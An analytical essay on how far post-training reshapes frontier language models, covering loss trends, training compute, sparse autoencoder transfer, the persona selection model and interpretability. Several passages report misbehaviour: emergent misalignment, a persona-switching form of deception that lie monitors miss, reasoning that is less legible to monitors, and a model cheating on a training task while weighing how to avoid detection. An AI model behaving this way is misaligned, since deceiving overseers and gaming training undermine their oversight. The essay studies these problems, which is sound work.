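From GPT-4o to o3, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 40.5% to 40.6%, while the index rose by 22 points. Anthropic has put the trend among its own leading models at about 13.6 points a year. At that rate, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model but gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

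In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but equal losses don't prove that the base models would benefit equally from it. Mao and colleagues found that a little carefully selected text late in pretraining can greatly change how much a model gains from later training, and a developer could add such text without changing the average loss much. Reasoning models also write far more before they answer, so part of the 22-point gain comes from extra computation on each problem.

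Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's base models improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published losses and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 equals about 15 months of progress at the earlier rate and about two months at the later one.

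These measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI used a small set of held-out code from its own codebase, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons across that change. But if the acceleration is real, the gains of 2026 are poor evidence of what post-training does, because the base models were improving at the same time. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 come much closer to isolating the effect of post-training.

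Pachocki and Kaplan describe that stage in different terms. Pachocki writes that AI developers' methods are "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset, which is close to the elicitation view. Raschka likewise says that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Kaplan says that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. I wouldn't read much into Pachocki's and Kaplan's choice of verbs, because both are writing about how to measure and limit progress, and neither offers evidence about circuits.

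Kaplan also attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. This doesn't show which stage mattered more, since a better algorithm can improve pretraining, reinforcement learning or both.

### How far published studies are from frontier training

Most experiments that compare circuits or features use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many cover only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. A leading company can train at a far larger scale, and counting arithmetic operations gives a rough estimate of the gap. Generating a token takes about 2 operations for each parameter the model uses, and training on it takes about 6 more.

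A study that trains a 7-billion-parameter model for 500 steps, with 512 answers of 2,000 tokens at each step, would process about 500 million tokens and use about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations. R1-Zero uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. If its five million or so answers averaged 8,000 tokens, its reinforcement learning took roughly $10^{22}$ operations, some 400 times as many.

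For Anthropic's models, only an upper limit on total training compute is public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a later clarification by McCandlish that this total includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that the largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

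The total doesn't show how much computing went to reinforcement learning. If a model used $10^{26}$ operations and a tenth of them went to that stage, it would have had about 800 times as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero and more than 300,000 times as much as the model in the small study. At 1%, it would still have had tens of thousands of times as much as the model in the small study. Anthropic has started to report how it divides its computing power, one of three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but a company-wide split doesn't show how long any particular model trained.

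Using more computation in training doesn't necessarily produce different mechanisms. A larger base model may already contain more of the methods it needs, so a long run could mostly make good methods reliable. R1-Zero's long run left most of its weights unchanged after rounding, and prolonged reinforcement learning on a small model gave mixed results. Still, we can't extend results from the small runs to runs with 10,000 or more times as much computation just by assuming that nothing new happens at larger scales.

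### Features that survive post-training

AI companies' own researchers can study the internals of models whose weights nobody else can access. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, collect much of what they and others have found. They report that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version, citing several studies of open models and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with that model.

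The transfer of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from base models to deployed models is good evidence that most of the concepts a deployed model represents were there after pretraining. It is weaker evidence about whether later training added new concepts, because an SAE trained on the base model can miss them. Suppose the SAE fails to explain 20% of the variation in the base model's activations and 22% in the trained model's. The SAE has transferred well, but the extra 2% could easily include a new feature that matters on a few decisive tokens.

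Transfer is still useful because researchers can follow one feature from checkpoint to checkpoint. Anthropic does this kind of work with features for distress and for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes finding such features in transcripts of worrying behaviour and then using them to monitor other transcripts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, names Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on his team.

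Long transcripts make this difficult, since an SAE produces a separate list of active features for every token. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over each turn of conversation before training the SAE. When an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the SAE trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time, though they were less useful for picking out one turn from ten (74% against 95%). Even this published example from a leading company used a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

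The most informative results concern personas, the characters that a model can imitate. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code that nobody asked for may also start to express a wish to harm people, which is called emergent misalignment. According to Marks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o and found several SAE features that were more active in the misaligned versions. The "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly. Adding it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour.

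The same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so GPT-4o seems to have become misaligned largely by using an existing representation more strongly. This is rare causal evidence of amplification in a deployed model. But the fine-tuning was narrow and short compared with a full post-training run, and it changed the model's character rather than teaching it to solve harder problems.

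Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar directions for "evil", flattery and a tendency to make things up. A prompt, a few examples in the conversation or further training could each move a model along them. The "evil" direction breaks down into narrower features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, each of which is active on pretraining text of that kind.

Lu and colleagues (2025) found another direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. The ordinary assistant is at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. Steering a model toward the other extreme seems to make it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant, and emotional conversations can have some of the same effect. The axis also exists in the base versions of these models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble an assistant. Post-training apparently moved the model's default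 position along an axis that already existed after pretraining.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues combine these results into a general account, the persona selection model. In this account, a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, because predicting a speech or a forum argument requires some model of who is writing. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with the Assistant, and its traits explain most of what the system does. They credit the idea to earlier writers and aim to state it precisely and test it against evidence.

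A stricter version treats fine-tuning as conditioning, in the sense used in probability theory. Given a prompt $x$, the base model implicitly weighs several hypotheses $h$ about what kind of author is writing. Training on an answer $y$ makes the hypotheses that predicted it more likely, roughly as Bayes' rule would:

$$P(h \mid x, y) = \frac{P(h \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h' \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, h')}$$

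Suppose the model starts out 98% confident that the assistant is helpful and competent. It gives 1% each to a malicious author and a careless one. An unrequested security hole has a probability of 0.1% from the helpful author, 50% from the malicious one and 30% from the careless one. If the user had asked for insecure code, the three probabilities might be 90%, 90% and 50%. These invented figures give:

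| Author | Before training | After unrequested insecure code | After requested insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and competent | 98% | 11% | 98.4% |
| Malicious | 1% | 56% | 1.0% |
| Careless | 1% | 33% | 0.6% |

A real training step moves a model much less than this, but the direction matches what researchers have observed. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the prompt didn't request can cause broad misalignment. Adding a request for insecure code to each training prompt, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevents this. The outputs are identical in both cases, so the difference is hard to explain by looking only at which outputs the training rewards.

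If the conditioning view were exactly right, post-training could only amplify existing mechanisms, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis with zero prior probability stays at zero. Similarly, the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives zero probability to any answer that had zero probability under the starting model.

Marks and colleagues give three reasons to expect post-training to reuse existing mechanisms. Nearly all post-training consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, which are less varied than pretraining text. Developers also reward behaviour that a helpful and knowledgeable person might show. Finally, training tends to adapt what already works, much as evolution adapted a common ancestor's forelimb into arms, wings and flippers.

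Reinforcement learning can work without characters from pretraining, as it does in chess programs that learn by self-play. Marks and colleagues also cite work by Donoway and colleagues in which small language models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

### Where conditioning falls short

Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, partly because of an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a message from a user who proposed a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a plan to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

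The bias towards the assistant's preferred outcome appeared across 50 variants with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The base version of the same model gave each side about 50% in most cases. Pure prediction gives no reason for a fair coin to favour the assistant's preferences, and the model was writing the user's words, which post-training rarely trains it to do.

Post-training gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a disposition that its base model lacked, and the disposition appeared in a setting far from its training. Nobody has established how this happened. The network as a whole may have acquired the assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to predict that events turn out as the assistant would like. The assistant's traits might also have spread to every character the model writes. Only the first explanation suggests goals outside any persona, and the experiment can't distinguish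 between the three.

Outside conversations, though, the trained models usually still behave like base models. Without the formatting that marks a conversation, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as a fragment of a data file and completed the file.

Minder and colleagues found with crosscoders that some features are also new. Marks and colleagues say these made up under 1% of features in that study, and that there is no good way yet to judge how much new learning they represent. They warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned from scratch. If so, researchers would find mostly reused features, whatever the true proportions.

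The effect could be large. If a trained model had 900 reused features and 100 new ones, and researchers could interpret 60% of the reused features but only 10% of the new ones, they would identify 540 reused features and 10 new ones. They might then report that about 2% of the model's features are new, when the real figure is 10%. Most of the evidence from deployed models depends on someone recognising what a feature stands for, so it could have this bias.

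Selecting a persona can itself require new mechanisms. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up.

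The second solution recombines two old characters under a new rule for choosing between them. An alarm that monitors a direction for lying would also miss the deception, because neither character lies and the deception comes from switching between them. No one has found such a rule in a deployed model, but the example shows why findings about a model's honesty might not carry over even if an SAE transfers perfectly.

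### Whether heavy reinforcement learning leaves human-like personas behind

Marks and colleagues expect the elicitation argument to weaken as companies scale up post-training. Longer training gives a network more opportunity to learn behaviour from scratch and generally moves it further from its base model. They didn't have the impression that the persona selection model predicted behaviour any less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. That is an informal judgement by people who use the persona selection model in their work, and they say this model could become much less useful.

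They suggest that the break might come when a task no longer suits any human-like character, such as reading industrial sensors or running machinery in hundreds of factories at once. This prediction is complicated by the fact that later models are pretrained on text about earlier AI assistants, so they can draw on a character that didn't exist a few years ago.

Critics think the break may come sooner, in mathematics and programming. Suppose a model's attempts at a hard problem range from ordinary to exceptional. Circuits that learned to predict human writers should contribute more to the ordinary attempts, because the pretraining data contains many similar ones. If only the exceptional attempts earn a reward, each update weakens those circuits relative to whatever produced the better reasoning. After enough updates, the model may reason in ways that no author in its training data did. The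 critics also argue that post-training cannot select a superhuman character, because the data contains none.

The argument starts from amplification, since the model has to produce exceptional attempts before training can reward them. Small advantages might then accumulate into different circuits, but the theory doesn't settle whether they do. Other researchers reply that the strengthened circuits would mostly handle mathematics or code, and could serve whatever goal the user sets while leaving the model's character much the same. I find that reply plausible for now, but neither side has measured it. Testing it would require comparing which features are active in rewarded and unrewarded attempts throughout a very long run.

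Change is most visible in the written reasoning of recent models. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was often hard to read, which is partly why DeepSeek began R1's training with readable examples. A persona that reasons like a human author wouldn't normally switch languages mid-argument. But the model learned both languages in pretraining, so the mixing is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't preserve style than that it created a new way of thinking.

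Two newer results concern how much of a model's reasoning appears in writing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reinforcement learning might be responsible, but pretraining might be too, because OpenAI's base models improved rapidly over the same period and a stronger base model can do more in a single pass through the network. Outsiders can't separate the two effects without the base versions or the intermediate checkpoints. The persona selection model doesn't lead to a clear prediction either. Marks and colleagues expect reasoning to stay legible if the network treats it as the Assistant's own thoughts, but the network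 may instead treat it as a private calculation for working out what the Assistant would do.

### How far full explanation has got

Tracing every important circuit in a frontier model before and after reinforcement learning would answer much of this question, but Lindsey's article makes that seem unlikely soon. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

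The new work includes detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning and finding its cause. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool that trains Claude to explain its own activations in words. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations indicated that it was internally considering how to avoid detection. The tool also helped researchers find the training data that led an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

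These translations don't establish that the models still think in human concepts, because the tool can produce only ordinary language. It would describe an unfamiliar internal state in familiar words too, perhaps badly. Lists of labelled features are biased towards recognisable concepts in the same way. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such tools but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

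Some researchers remain more hopeful about explaining whole networks. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises recent work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which argues that individual neurons are easier to understand than most people assumed. In one Goodfire experiment, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons seemed to have a single describable role. If this holds for the largest models, comparing them before and after training could become much easier, since neurons keep their positions during training and need no separately trained dictionary. People outside the companies that build those models don't know whether it holds, because the companies don't publish the architectures.
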